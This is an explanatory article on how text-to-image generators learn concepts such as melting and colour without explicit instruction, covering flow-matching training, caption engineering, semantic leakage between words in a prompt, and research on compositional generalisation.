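# Cross-modal transfer in generative models: how image generators learn concepts such as melting and colour without explicit instruction

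## How an image generator learns from captioned pictures

A text-to-image generator is a program that produces a picture to match a written description, called a prompt. Its main part is a neural network, a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set these weights by training the network on millions or billions of captioned pictures. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion pictures a week with the company's tools.

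Image generators can draw a clock that sags and drips like warm wax, and they usually make a banana yellow when the prompt doesn't specify a colour. No programmer wrote a rule for either, but ordinary training could produce both abilities.

### From prompt to picture

Most current generators have three parts, which *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) lists as a text encoder, a generator network and a VAE (variational autoencoder). If somebody types "a melting clock", the encoder turns the words into numbers, the generator network builds a picture in compressed form, and the VAE expands it into pixels.

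Often a language model rewrites the prompt before the image generator receives it. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes an open system that passes short requests to GPT-6, which fills in the content and layout that the user left out. In *i1* (2026), Zeng, Luo and colleagues trained a test model only on long captions. It scored 0.17 on the short prompts of the GenEval benchmark, and 0.73 once a small language model had expanded them into paragraphs. A rewriter that turns "a melting clock" into a paragraph about softened metal sagging over a shelf has already described much of what melting looks like. It is therefore worth checking whether the prompt was rewritten before crediting the image generator with the concept.

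The text encoder then splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and those around it. Early generators mostly used CLIP-type encoders, which come from networks that match pictures to captions. Zeng and colleagues describe a later move to T5, a language model, and most recently to large language models, some of which also take pictures as input. Developers usually keep the encoder frozen, so its weights don't change while the generator network trains.

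The picture starts as noise, a grid of random numbers. The grid is in the latent space, the compressed numerical space where the generator works. According to *FullFlow* (2026), the VAE of Stable Diffusion 3, a well-known open model, turns a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 positions with 16 numbers at each, which is a twelfth of the numbers in the original.

The generator network changes this grid step by step. At each step it takes in the current grid, the time (how far along the process is) and the text vectors, and outputs a direction in which to change every number. A simple numerical routine then moves the grid slightly in that direction. The i1 experiments use 250 of these steps. The text influences the picture through attention, an operation in which each patch of the grid draws on the vectors of all the tokens, so "melting" and "clock" can both affect every region.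 After the last step, the VAE's decoder converts the grid to pixels. The decoder never receives the prompt, so if the picture shows a melted clock, the melting was already represented in the latent grid.

### The training objective

Training starts from the finished picture. Developers take a real picture with its caption, compress it with the VAE's encoder into a clean latent $z_1$, and draw a grid of random noise $z_0$ of the same size. They pick a random time $t$ between 0 and 1 and blend the two grids in that proportion. The network receives the blend and has to output the difference between the clean latent and the noise. This difference is the velocity, and the method is flow matching. In the notation of Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Color Subspace*, with the caption's vectors $c$ written out, training makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as it can:

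$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(z_t,t,c)-(z_1-z_0)\rVert^2\,\right],\qquad z_t=(1-t)\,z_0+t\,z_1$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the network's output, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures, noise samples and times. Some papers reverse the direction of $t$, which only flips the sign of the target.

Earlier diffusion models learned to predict the noise instead, and theorists often prefer to discuss the score, the direction in which a noisy picture should change to become more probable under the data. The two predictions are equivalent, because the score is the predicted noise with its sign reversed, divided by the current strength of the noise. *Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct* (2026) gives exact formulas for converting either one to the velocity. The choice of what to predict can change how heavily training weighs errors at different noise levels, and *A Unified Measure-Theoretic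 View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) makes this scaling factor explicit for noise prediction. Because the predictions can be converted into one another, a theoretical result about the score usually carries over to the flow-matching models that most leading developers now train.

No network can get the prediction exactly right, because the noise hides the picture. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the best possible prediction is an average over all the clean pictures that could lie under the noise. When the noise is heavy, almost any picture could lie under it, so most of the information about which pictures are likely comes from the caption. The word "clock" shifts the average towards clocks. If the training pictures with "melting" in their captions tend to have drooping edges and puddles, the word "melting" shifts the average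 towards those features. The network can lower its loss by using any regularity that narrows the prediction, whether or not a developer had it in mind.

The formula has symbols for pictures, noise, time and captions, but none for melting or colour. A wall in the wrong shade of red raises the loss only because some of the numbers are wrong, and an edge in the wrong place raises it in the same way. The VAE's separate objective, which rewards faithful, realistic reconstruction and a well-organised latent space, has no term for melting or colour either.

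The Qwen team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a final round of reinforcement learning with reward models, which are networks that score finished pictures for qualities such as aesthetics and agreement with the prompt. If the prompt asks for a melted clock, a reward for agreement would presumably favour a clock that looks melted over one that doesn't. This stage may well sharpen the concept of melting, though it still involves no written definition of it.

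### Where the teaching comes from

The loss has no term for melting or colour, so the network has to learn about them from the data. The examples vary widely in how deliberately they were made to illustrate these concepts.

Explicit instruction means a rule, label or training target that somebody wrote to teach one particular concept. Image generators do get some of it, clearly so for layout. For some of their pictures, the MOSS-Image developers listed the objects with the coordinates of a box around each, and used these lists as training captions. On a test of putting objects where the prompt wants them, the objects that a detector could find overlapped their requested boxes by 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.44 for the next best system. The developers did not isolate how much of this came from the lists. Colour probably gets some explicit instruction too. The training data for Qwen-Image-2.0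 include before-and-after pairs with an editing instruction, and one category covers changes to attributes, such as turning a red car blue. None of the categories in the report is about melting, though an individual pair might be.

Incidental supervision, in which a caption happens to mention the concept, is weaker. Captions were once whatever text appeared beside a picture on the web. Vision-language models, which take in pictures and produce text, now write most of them for developers, so the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) treats captions as something developers engineer. For instance, when a picture had both an original and a rewritten caption, MOSS-Image's developers used the original 20% of the time and the rewritten one 80% of the time.

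The captioning model's instructions therefore matter, and for one large collection they are public. Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026), in *GPIC*, released 100 million training pictures together with the prompts used to caption them. The prompts for long, medium and tag-style captions all instruct the model to include visible colour. The prompt for short captions, which make up 45% of the total, calls for simple visible details and gives a red tie, a blue bottle and a white car as examples. The prompts also mention material and texture, but none mentions melting. The closest term is "condition", in the prompt for tags, which make up 1% of the captions. The caption for a picture of a melting candle therefore includes the word "melting" only if the model happens to produce it without a specific instruction.

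Image generators get more deliberate instruction in colour than in melting, because somebody arranged for colour words to appear in an enormous number of captions, while "melting" appears by chance. But nobody specified what red looks like, so the network has to work that out from the pictures the word accompanies. This comparison isn't possible for commercial systems because most leading developers do not disclose their training data, as Zeng and colleagues complain.

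The pixels also contain regularities that no caption mentions, and these must vastly outnumber the rest. One 19-word GPIC caption mentions a bird on a bare branch, a cloudy sky and some distant mountains. A picture of average size in that collection has about 280,000 pixels, and the loss covers all of them, including those that show the texture of the bark, the blur of the mountains and the light on the feathers. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021), the announcement of an early generator, gives the example of a prompt for a painting of a capybara in a field at sunrise. Depending on how the animal stands, the picture may need a shadow, which the prompt never mentions.

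During training, developers commonly remove the captions from some of the examples, often about a tenth, so that the network also learns to generate pictures without captions. To generate a picture from a prompt, they run the network both with and without the prompt and exaggerate the difference between the two outputs, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely.

Developers know that a network can learn patterns the captions don't mention, because it sometimes learns unwanted ones. If watermarks often appear on pictures of beaches and no caption mentions them, the network may learn that beaches have watermarks. The MOSS-Image developers chose to keep pictures with watermarks, blurry faces and compression damage, and to mention those flaws in the captions so that the network would link each flaw to the words describing it.

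### From DALL·E to unified models

The DALL·E of 2021 worked differently from the design above. It was a single transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it treated a caption and its picture as one sequence of tokens. The caption took up to 256 tokens. A discrete VAE turned the picture into 1,024 more, one for each cell of a 32-by-32 grid, each from a fixed vocabulary of 8,192 visual codes. The transformer trained by predicting the next token in the sequence. It had no separately trained text encoder, so everything it learned about words came from captions. Its training objective had no term for melting or colour either, yet the model could perform several kinds of picture-to-picture translation, which OpenAI had neither anticipated nor done anything to encourage.

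Latent diffusion models, which Stable Diffusion made popular from 2022, represent images with continuous numbers instead of fixed visual codes, and generate them by gradually removing noise instead of predicting the next token. Most also process the text with a separate network, which has had its own, much more extensive training. MOSS-Image has this design. Its generator, a network of 5 billion weights trained from scratch on about 3 billion pictures, takes its text vectors from a frozen language model of 9 billion weights.

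The unified multimodal models of 2025 and 2026 again use one network to read text and to interpret and generate pictures. Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, sort them by how they produce pictures. Some predict visual tokens one after another, as DALL·E did, some add a flow-matching component to that process, and some recover both text and pictures from corrupted tokens. The version they describe as widely used predicts text token by token and makes pictures by diffusion or flow matching. Visual-token prediction has also returned outside the unified models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes an image generator that predicts visual tokens from a vocabulary of 196,560 codes. Its developers built it from an existing language model, whereas DALL·E learned language only from captions.

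### Cross-modal transfer and colour mapping

Cross-modal transfer means that something learned from one kind of data or task becomes usable in another. In a text-to-image system it runs from text to pictures. A language model's training text contains a great deal about melting: wax does it, heat causes it, things droop and drip. If the encoder's vector for "melting" resembles its vectors for "dripping" and "sagging", the generator could draw a melting clock partly from pictures whose captions had only those other words. (Where the encoder is a vision-language model such as Qwen3-VL, some of what it passes on came from pictures in the first place.)

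Studies disagree about how much training on text alone helps. *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that generators trained from scratch on captioned pictures alone matched or beat systems with large pretrained encoders, and that adding a phase of text-only training did not help. Meta's *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that more text led to better pictures. The results may differ because the first study held the total training budget fixed, so text replaced captioned pictures, while the second held the picture data fixed and added text. Text may be useful in addition to captioned pictures but a poor substitute for them. Both studies measured general quality and agreement with prompts, which reveals little about how well a generator learns one uncommon concept.

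In a unified model, cross-modal transfer means that learning a concept through one skill, such as reading or answering questions about pictures, lets the model use it in another, such as drawing. Transfer can also go from drawing to the other skills. Sharing a network does not guarantee transfer. In one of the designs that Wu and colleagues tested, joint training improved the model's understanding of images but made its drawing worse. When the Meta researchers removed a colour from the drawing examples but kept it in the captioning and question-answering examples, the model drew that colour no better than if the colour had been missing from all the training examples.

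"Colour mapping" is an even looser term, used for at least three different abilities. One is colour naming, the link from a colour word to a colour value, which captions teach directly. Pach and colleagues relied on this link when they prompted a generator for plain walls in 26 colours, as part of showing that colour has an orderly geometry in the latent space. Another is putting each colour on the right object, which is harder. DALL·E tended to mix up which garment was red and which was yellow as the number of objects grew.

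Palette transfer is another case, in which a user supplies a picture and wants its colours applied to a different one. Explicit instruction is at least available here, since the editing data for Qwen-Image-2.0 include style transfer across pictures.

The remaining ability is knowing the usual colours of objects. The generator makes bananas yellow and fire engines red even when the prompt doesn't mention colour. Captions that name the colour help but aren't necessary, because yellow bananas in the training pictures are enough to pull the average towards yellow. A text encoder may also add information from what people have written about bananas.

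## Pictures that contain things the prompt did not ask for

A prompt never specifies everything in a picture. Someone who types "a melting clock" has not said which way the clock sags, what it lies on or where the light comes from, so the generator has to supply those details. Users don't notice most of them because they are roughly what the users would have chosen.

Unrequested content can be a useful inference, a default or an error. A useful inference is a detail that the prompt implies, such as the shadow of OpenAI's capybara. A default is the usual choice for a detail that the prompt leaves open, such as yellow for a banana. An error is something that the prompt rules out or gives no reason to include. All three definitions depend partly on what the user meant, which can't be determined from the picture.

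### What DALL·E did in 2021

When OpenAI announced DALL·E in January 2021, it listed "combining unrelated concepts in plausible ways" among the model's abilities. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind the announcement, gives the example of a tapir made of accordion. Some pictures showed a tapir with an accordion for a body. In others, the accordion's keyboard or bass took the shape of the animal's trunk or legs. The prompt named the tapir and the accordion but didn't specify which part of the accordion should become which part of the tapir.

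DALL·E could translate one picture into another, although its developers had not planned for this. In one example, Ramesh and colleagues gave the model the top part of a cat photo, as tokens, with a caption requesting the same cat as a sketch at the bottom. The model filled in the rest of the image with a sketch of a similar-looking cat. With limited reliability, it could also recolour the animal, flip the picture upside down or put the cat on a postage stamp. The user had asked for these results, but the developers had not expected the model to produce them. The task was less foreign to the model than it sounds, though, because half a photo plus a caption is an ordinary input for a next-token predictor.

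These examples show what DALL·E could do but give little evidence of how often it did it, because OpenAI showed only the best 32 of 512 pictures, as ranked by CLIP, for each caption in its interactive examples. The paper also reports that when asked for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, DALL·E sometimes drew both animals in sweaters, or drew the hedgehog walking a smaller hedgehog. The dog's sweater may well come from the same ability as the accordion tapir, since in both pictures a quality of one thing ends up on another, although the user wanted that only for the tapir.

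### Two meanings of one word

A person who reads "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium" may picture an animal or a wooden stick, but not both. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) found that DALL·E 2 drew both in 11 of 12 pictures. They collected 17 prompts with this effect, and on average about 80% of the pictures showed two meanings of the same word.

The researchers chose prompts that would bring out the effect, so the 80% figure doesn't describe ordinary use. Most of the prompts added context for a word's less common meaning, which brought that meaning into the picture without removing the usual one. The word "fan" tended to produce the cooling machine, while "a fan at a hot sports event" produced both a machine and a sports supporter in all 12 pictures. More explicit wording usually solved the problem. For example, "a fruit bat" produced only the animal.

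Doubling is much rarer when nobody selects the prompts for it. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compiled 171 English words with at least two meanings that a picture can show. They gave each word, with no context, to 11 open models and generated 50 pictures per word and model. Crowd workers ticked every meaning they could find in each picture, and labelled about 95% of the pictures as not doubled. The doubling rate varied widely between words, from 59.5% for "heel", 57.4% for "diamond" and 42.2% for "capital" to 2.5% for "crane" and zero for "anchor". Rassin and colleagues had found that "bass" and "date" doubled in DALL·E 2 even without context. In the 11 open models, those words doubled in 3.8% and 6.9% of pictures, respectively.

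The rate of doubling could be higher for full sentences with ambiguous words, because context caused most of the doubling in DALL·E 2 and these single-word prompts had none. The human counts are also uncertain. Workers could not agree on about one picture in ten, and some pictures are hard to classify. One picture for "bark" shows a catlike animal emerging from a tree trunk, which counts as doubled only if the animal makes the viewer think of a barking dog.

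Some pictures also show a character or product whose name contains the prompt word. "Stitch" frequently produced the cartoon character of that name, and "bat" often produced Batman. One picture for "beetle" shows an insect-shaped car like a Volkswagen Beetle. One picture for "jelly" shows a girl turning into jelly.

Translation can introduce an unwanted meaning before the image generator starts. Systems that accept languages other than English generally translate the prompt into English first, so the Russian word for a romantic meeting becomes "date", which is also a fruit. Kaskov and colleagues tested 37 meanings of 17 words this way with the model Playground 2.5, which drew an unintended meaning in 50% of the pictures. When a language model expanded the Russian prompt before translation, the figure fell to 22%.

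For English words, expanding the prompt helped less clearly. In another model, Pixart Alpha, it reduced doubling from 5.54% to 5.03% as counted by people, and from 9.58% to 5.66% as counted by an automatic judge. The rate varied widely between words. With expanded prompts, Pixart Alpha never doubled "capital" but doubled "cape" in 84% of pictures, possibly because some of the expanded prompts described both meanings.

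### Meanings that leak into other parts of the picture

Semantic leakage is a wider problem in which the meaning of one word affects a part of the picture it was not meant to describe. When Rassin and colleagues prompted DALL·E 2 for a fish and a gold ingot, the fish came out golden too. Without the word "gold", no golden fish appeared. They compared six prompts of this type with nearly identical controls that lacked the suspected cause. The property appeared on both objects in 97.2% of the pictures for the original prompts and 15.2% for the controls.

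Whole objects can also leak. The prompt "a zebra and a street" reliably produced a street with a zebra crossing. Across ten prompts of this kind, the leaked property appeared in 92.5% of pictures, against 6.6% for the controls. The zebra example is weaker evidence than these averages suggest, because its control, "a zebra and a gravel street", kept the zebra and changed the street. Gravel streets rarely have crossings, with or without a zebra. A better test of whether the zebra was responsible would use pictures of an ordinary street with no zebra.

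Rassin and colleagues also asked DALL·E 2 for a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site. It drew two kinds of crane, the bird and the machine, although the prompt did not contain the word "crane". With just "a bird and a construction site", the effect disappeared. They suggest that the model maps the prompt to concepts before it draws. That would explain the result, but construction cranes are also tall and long-necked, so the model may instead have applied the bird's adjectives to the construction site.

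They left open whether the text encoder or the generator network was to blame.

### Tracing the leak to the text encoder

Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, found a way to test the encoder separately. They worked mainly with FLUX-schnell, an open generator whose main text encoder is T5. Once the encoder has processed a prompt, every token $i$ has a vector $h_i$. They chose a set of tokens $S$, kept the vectors of those tokens, and replaced all the others with $p_i$, the vectors that the encoder produces for meaningless padding:

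$$\tilde{t}_i=\begin{cases}h_i & \text{if } i\in S\\ p_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The generator then draws a picture from the altered vectors $\tilde{t}_i$, which shows what the chosen tokens represent by themselves. T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only the vector for "lic" produces a pelican. Usually one or two tokens carry the entire meaning of a word or phrase, so if the surrounding words distort one of those vectors, the picture can show the wrong concept. The vector for "pool" by itself produces a pool table when it comes from "a pool by a table", but a swimming pool when it comes from "a pool by a chair".

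To study such mistakes, Kaplan and colleagues started with the prompts of Rassin and colleagues and had GPT-4o write more. They kept a prompt only if human annotators found the intended meaning completely clear but the generated picture showed the wrong one. This left 110 prompts. FLUX-schnell leaked on 94% of them, and the related model FLUX-dev on 79%. These percentages don't measure how common leakage is, because the prompts were chosen for having produced wrong pictures.

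For each prompt, the researchers generated two images of the ambiguous word, one from its vector in the full prompt ("bats fly around a baseball stadium") and one from its vector in a short phrase ("bats fly"). In 93% of cases, the full-prompt vector produced the wrong object and the short-phrase vector produced the right one. The error was therefore already in the encoder's output before the generator network ran.

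They then inserted the short-phrase vector into the full prompt and changed nothing else. As predicted, leakage fell from 94% to 14% in FLUX-schnell and from 79% to 20% in FLUX-dev. This intervention is much stronger evidence than the error rates because it shows that the distorted vector was causing most of the wrong pictures.

The finding may not apply to DALL·E 2, which relied on CLIP. CLIP concentrates much of a prompt's meaning in a special token at the end. In SDXL-Turbo, a model with a CLIP encoder, 55% of words and phrases had no single token that could produce them, compared with 11% in FLUX-schnell.

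Leakage is also much less common in ordinary prompts. Kaplan and colleagues examined 15,950 pairs of words or phrases from two standard benchmarks, and in about 11% of them, one item carried visual information about the other. Some of that is expected, since "old" ought to affect "man". The 11% is approximate because it relies on a vision-language model's judgments of the pictures, which matched human judgments 81% of the time in a check on 50 cases.

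Nano-Banana, Google's image generator, is closed, so outsiders can't inspect or replace its vectors. Kaplan and colleagues therefore tested it with pairs of prompts. They replaced the misleading cue in each of the 110 prompts with a neutral one, so that "bats flying above a baseball stadium" became "bats flying above a football stadium". They counted a leak only when the football version showed the animal and the baseball version did not. The leak rate was 26%.

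That is far below 94%, but the two figures measure slightly different things. The paired test doesn't count any prompt that goes wrong in both versions, and the prompts were in the set because another model had failed on them. Nano-Banana probably does leak less, but the real difference may be smaller than the gap between the two figures. Its rate rose to 42% when the ambiguous word came after the cue. An encoder in which each token depends only on earlier tokens would produce this pattern, but so might a language model that rewrites the prompt, and the test can't distinguish between them.

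Leakage can also be reduced in the generator network. *DeLeaker* (Ventura, Toker and colleagues, 2026) does this by adjusting attention while the picture forms, to weaken excessive links between separate objects. One example is a raccoon climbing a tree with a possum walking below, two animals whose features could easily mix. The paper also introduces a dataset of 1,130 leaks that people had verified. The method doesn't show that leaks begin in the generator network, since weakening attention could also block a leak that started in the encoder.

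### The same habit in language models

Leakage also occurs when models generate text. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, gave GPT-4o the opening "He likes yellow. He works as a", and the model continued with "school bus driver". When the prompt described a man who liked koalas, the model gave his favourite food as eucalyptus leaves.

They wrote 109 such prompts, each with a control that left out the stray concept, such as "His favorite food is". Then they compared the model's answers to each pair and measured how often the answer to the prompt with the concept was closer to that concept in meaning. A model without leakage would score 50%, because either answer would be equally likely to be closer. GPT-4o scored between 70% and 85%, depending on the measure of similarity, and all 13 models scored well above 50%. Llama models tuned to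 follow instructions generally leaked more than their untuned versions.

When an image generator takes its text vectors from a language model, some unrequested associations could come from text alone. The vectors may already place yellow close to school buses before the generator network draws anything. But Gonen and colleagues measured the text that language models wrote, not the vectors an image generator would receive, so their results make this explanation plausible but don't demonstrate it.

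### Words that should only be lettering

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene*, found that when a user asks for a sign with certain words on it, those words often change the surrounding scene, though they should appear only as lettering.

This is hard to measure because the lettering mentions the thing in question, so a judge could read it instead of looking at the rest of the scene. Li and colleagues used software to find and blur the lettering, and covered it with a flat colour if it was still readable. They then asked a model that answers questions about pictures two yes-or-no questions about whether the rest of the scene showed what the words described. Each answer gave a score between 0 and 1, and they averaged the two. They tested 360 pictures from each image generator, covering 60 visual conditions such as the presence of an object or heavy fog.

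The average score was 0.727 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, 0.669 for Google's Nano-Banana-2, 0.644 for FLUX-2-dev and 0.535 for Qwen-Image. Two other open models, LongCat and Z-Image-Turbo, averaged about 0.38. Li and colleagues also scored pictures of the same scenes with neutral or meaningless lettering, and none of these baseline scores exceeded 0.5. The judge seems fairly reliable, if a little conservative. When it scored a picture above 0.5, human annotators agreed 97% of the time, but it missed about 18% of the leaks they found.

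Failure to write the words properly can't fully explain why their meaning appears in the scene, because the two commercial systems reproduced more than 90% of the requested words and still had the highest scores. The original Nano-Banana had done better than the FLUX models on ambiguous words. Perhaps stronger language processing helps a generator choose the right meaning of "bat" and also leads it to extract more meaning from a sign. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different model versions and different measures.

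### One picture, three readings

One example from Li and colleagues is a documentary shot with a subtitle about a drone soaring above a mountain landscape. The prompt mentions the drone only in the subtitle, so a drone in the scene counts as leakage. But subtitles in real documentaries usually relate to what is on screen, so a film editor might consider the drone a useful inference. The model could also add the drone by default, if most of the subtitled pictures in its training data showed what their subtitles described.

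The zebra crossing is just as ambiguous. Rassin and colleagues treat it as an error, because the model has used the word "zebra" for both the animal and the crossing. But city streets often have crossings, so the model may have added one by default. An illustrator might also welcome it as a visual joke. A better control would replace the zebra with a horse and keep the same street. If the crossing disappeared, it was probably not a default. No control could distinguish the joke from the mistake, because the same picture could be either, depending on what the user wanted.

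Even the main subject of a picture can be something the user did not ask for when the generator has no source photo. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, reported in June that both systems had invented pictures when asked to restore a photo that was blank or missing.

Knowing whether somebody wanted a picture therefore does little to explain how the generator came to make it. There are three main rival explanations. The first is that the generator learns separate concepts, such as "tapir" and "accordion", and recombines them. The second is that new pictures come from smoothing between training examples and recombining small patches of them. The third is that text and pictures share a common structure, which lets a generator draw using what a network has learned from words.

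## The view that generators learn separate concepts and recombine them

On this view, a generator learns "clock" mostly from solid clocks and "melting" mostly from candles, ice and cheese, and combines the two concepts when a prompt contains both words. A generator that had separately learned 1,000 kinds of object, 20 colours and 50 conditions such as "melting", "rusty" and "broken" could in principle draw a million combinations, including many that no training picture shows. Compositional generalisation is researchers' term for correctly producing a combination of known concepts that never occurred together in training.

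The view accounts for much of what DALL·E and DALL·E 2 did. If "accordion" can shape a picture without its usual object, one would expect a model to be able to draw an accordion tapir. The view also explains leaks such as the golden fish, since a concept that can attach to any object can end up on the wrong one.

### Adding the scores of two concepts

The most direct argument for the view is that researchers can do the recombining by hand. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, derived a rule for it. Let $x$ be a picture, $c_1$ the concept "clock" and $c_2$ the concept "melting". By Bayes' rule, the probability of a picture given both concepts is

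$$p(x\mid c_1,c_2)\propto p(x)\,p(c_1,c_2\mid x)$$

The next step needs an assumption, which is that the two concepts are independent once the picture is given. The last factor then splits into $p(c_1\mid x)\,p(c_2\mid x)$. Bayes' rule turns each of these into a ratio, up to a constant:

$$p(x\mid c_1,c_2)\propto p(x)\,\frac{p(x\mid c_1)}{p(x)}\,\frac{p(x\mid c_2)}{p(x)}$$

The score is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the constants drop out:

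$$\nabla\log p(x\mid c_1,c_2)=\nabla\log p(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{2}\big[\nabla\log p(x\mid c_i)-\nabla\log p(x)\big]$$

The first term on the right is the unconditional score, which pushes the noisy picture towards a realistic picture of any kind. Each bracket is the extra push from one concept. At every step, the program runs the network once with no prompt, once with "clock" and once with "melting", then combines the results. Liu and colleagues also give each bracket a weight. With only one concept, the rule matches the usual method for exaggerating a prompt's effect.

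MIT's *AI system makes models like DALL-E 2 more creative* (2022) describes an ordinary diffusion model that received one long prompt for a pink sky, a blue mountain and cherry blossoms. It made the sky blue and everything in front of the mountains pink. Adding the scores of the three phrases put the colours in the right places. Liu and colleagues also tested this method on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple solid shapes. When they specified positions for three objects, its accuracy was 24% higher than that of the best alternative.

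The independence assumption is nearly harmless for a finished picture. Both the clock and the melting are plain to see, so learning that one is present reveals nothing more about the other. But the program adds the scores at every step, and at most steps the picture is still noisy. A drooping smear in a noisy picture could be a clock or a candle, and if it is melting, it is more likely to be a candle. *Diffusion Models with Double Guidance* (2025) points out that the concepts are not independent given the noisy picture, so the sum of the scores is biased.

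Strictly speaking, the rule also can't justify entirely new combinations, which are what make it interesting. Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, note that the product is zero wherever any $p(x\mid c_i)$ is zero. If every training clock is solid, a picture of a melting clock has zero probability under "clock", so the product is zero however probable the picture is under "melting".

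They tested this with models trained on pictures of a single object, which was in a different place for each model. Adding the models' scores to the usual unconditional score often produced pictures with no objects. When the researchers instead used the score of an empty scene as the background, several objects appeared together, though the pictures got worse as the number of objects grew.

Bradley and colleagues proved that the second method works under a stricter condition. Each concept $i$ must control its own part of the picture, $M_i$, and leave everything else as it would be in the background distribution $p_b$:

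$$p_i(x)=p_i(x_{M_i})\,p_b(x_{\text{rest}})$$

The parts must not overlap, and they must vary independently in the background. Objects in separate places nearly meet these conditions, apart from their shadows and occasional overlap. The style "oil painting" doesn't, because it affects every pixel. The proof also covers parts of an abstract feature space, in which style might be one set of numbers and subject another. There it guarantees only that the right distribution exists, and the usual step-by-step process may fail to sample from it. In one test, yellow objects combined well with blue ones but not with red ones.

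Bradley and colleagues combined prompts in SDXL, an open image generator, by adding their scores. "Photo of a dog" and "photo of a horse" produced a strange picture because both phrases control what the animal is, while "photo of a dog" and "photo, with red hat" combined properly. Combining "melting" with "clock" falls somewhere between these cases. "Melting" doesn't control what the object is, but it changes the clock's outline, so the two concepts can't control separate sets of pixels.

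### Why combined abilities can appear suddenly

A generator given "a melting clock" normally runs its network on the whole prompt rather than applying this rule, so any recombination has to happen inside the network. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) tests whether training produces this ability, using a problem small enough to control completely.

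Each of their pictures showed a circle or a triangle, which was red or blue and large or small. Instead of a caption, each picture had a three-digit code for these properties. The training set contained four of the eight possible kinds of object: the large red circle and the three kinds that differ from it in one property. The researchers then gave the model the codes for the other four.

The model first learned to draw the training kinds. Around the 20th pass through the data, it began to draw the unseen kinds that differ from some training kind in one property. It drew the small blue triangle, which differs from every training kind in at least two properties, correctly only around the 40th pass, and the improvement was abrupt.

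Okawa and colleagues explain the jump as the result of multiplying the model's accuracies on the separate concepts. Suppose a prompt needs four concepts and the model gets each one right 50% of the time, independently of the others. It then gets all four right in about 6% of pictures ($0.5^4$). If its accuracy on each concept rises to 90%, it gets all four right in about 66% of pictures ($0.9^4$). Correct pictures become about ten times as common, although accuracy on each concept has less than doubled.

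They also give a toy model of the timing. If a model has a chance $p$ of learning each concept at every training step and never forgets one, the probability that it has learned all $n$ concepts after $t$ steps is

$$P(n)=\big(1-(1-p)^t\big)^n$$

With $p$ at 1%, a single concept takes 230 steps to reach a 90% chance. Four concepts take 364 steps and eight take 432, so each doubling adds fairly few steps. If this is roughly how generators learn, a model that is slightly too weak for complicated prompts may need only a little more training to handle many of them.

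The improvement looks sudden partly because Okawa and colleagues multiplied the outputs of three classifiers, one for each property. A sum of the same outputs rose much more smoothly. The product is probably the better measure of success, though, because a user who wants a small blue triangle has little use for a small red one. In the run they examined closely, colour limited the score because most of the training pictures were red.

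The training pictures also determined whether the model separated the concepts. In another experiment, the only small objects in training were blue triangles. When the model received the codes for small circles, it drew small triangles, and further training on some of the missing kinds of picture did not fix this. A generator trained on "melting" only with candles might likewise draw wax whenever the word appeared in a prompt.

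### Concept space and hidden abilities

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues followed the learning process more closely by plotting a model's progress in what they call concept space, where each axis stands for one independent concept. With colour on one axis and size on the other, large red, large blue, small red and small blue circles are the four corners of a square. They trained models on 2,048 pictures of each kind except small blue circles. At intervals during training, they asked the models for small blue circles and used classifiers to locate the results in the square.

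The order of learning depended on what the researchers call the concept signal, which is how much the picture changes when the concept changes:

$$\sigma_i=\left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

Here $G$ is the process that makes a picture from a list of concept values $z$. A bright red and a bright blue differ more in their pixels than two similar purples, so they give colour a stronger signal. The model learned concepts with stronger signals faster. This follows from the loss, which penalises numerical errors and so falls most when the model gets large differences right.

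Requests for small blue circles first produced small red ones if size had the stronger signal, and large blue ones if colour did. In both cases, the model initially drew something close to a kind it had seen, and its outputs then turned sharply towards the combination it had not seen. The order of learning can also depend on spatial scale. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) reports that diffusion models learn local patterns first and only gradually learn to make the whole output coherent.

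Park and colleagues suspected that the model could already combine the concepts at the turn, before ordinary prompts produced the right picture. To test this, they added the internal vector for "blue" directly to the network's activations. Separately, they exaggerated the colour in the input, for example by changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Both methods produced small blue circles in all five runs from about 6,000 training steps. With ordinary prompts, some runs succeeded only after about 8,000 steps, and others never did.

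Neither method produced blue circles before the turn, so a strong push alone was not enough. The researchers also took the part of the fully trained network that processes the input and inserted it into earlier versions. Those versions then succeeded with ordinary prompts from about the same point in training as with the other methods. Late in training, the network therefore seems to be mostly learning to connect the input to an ability it already has.

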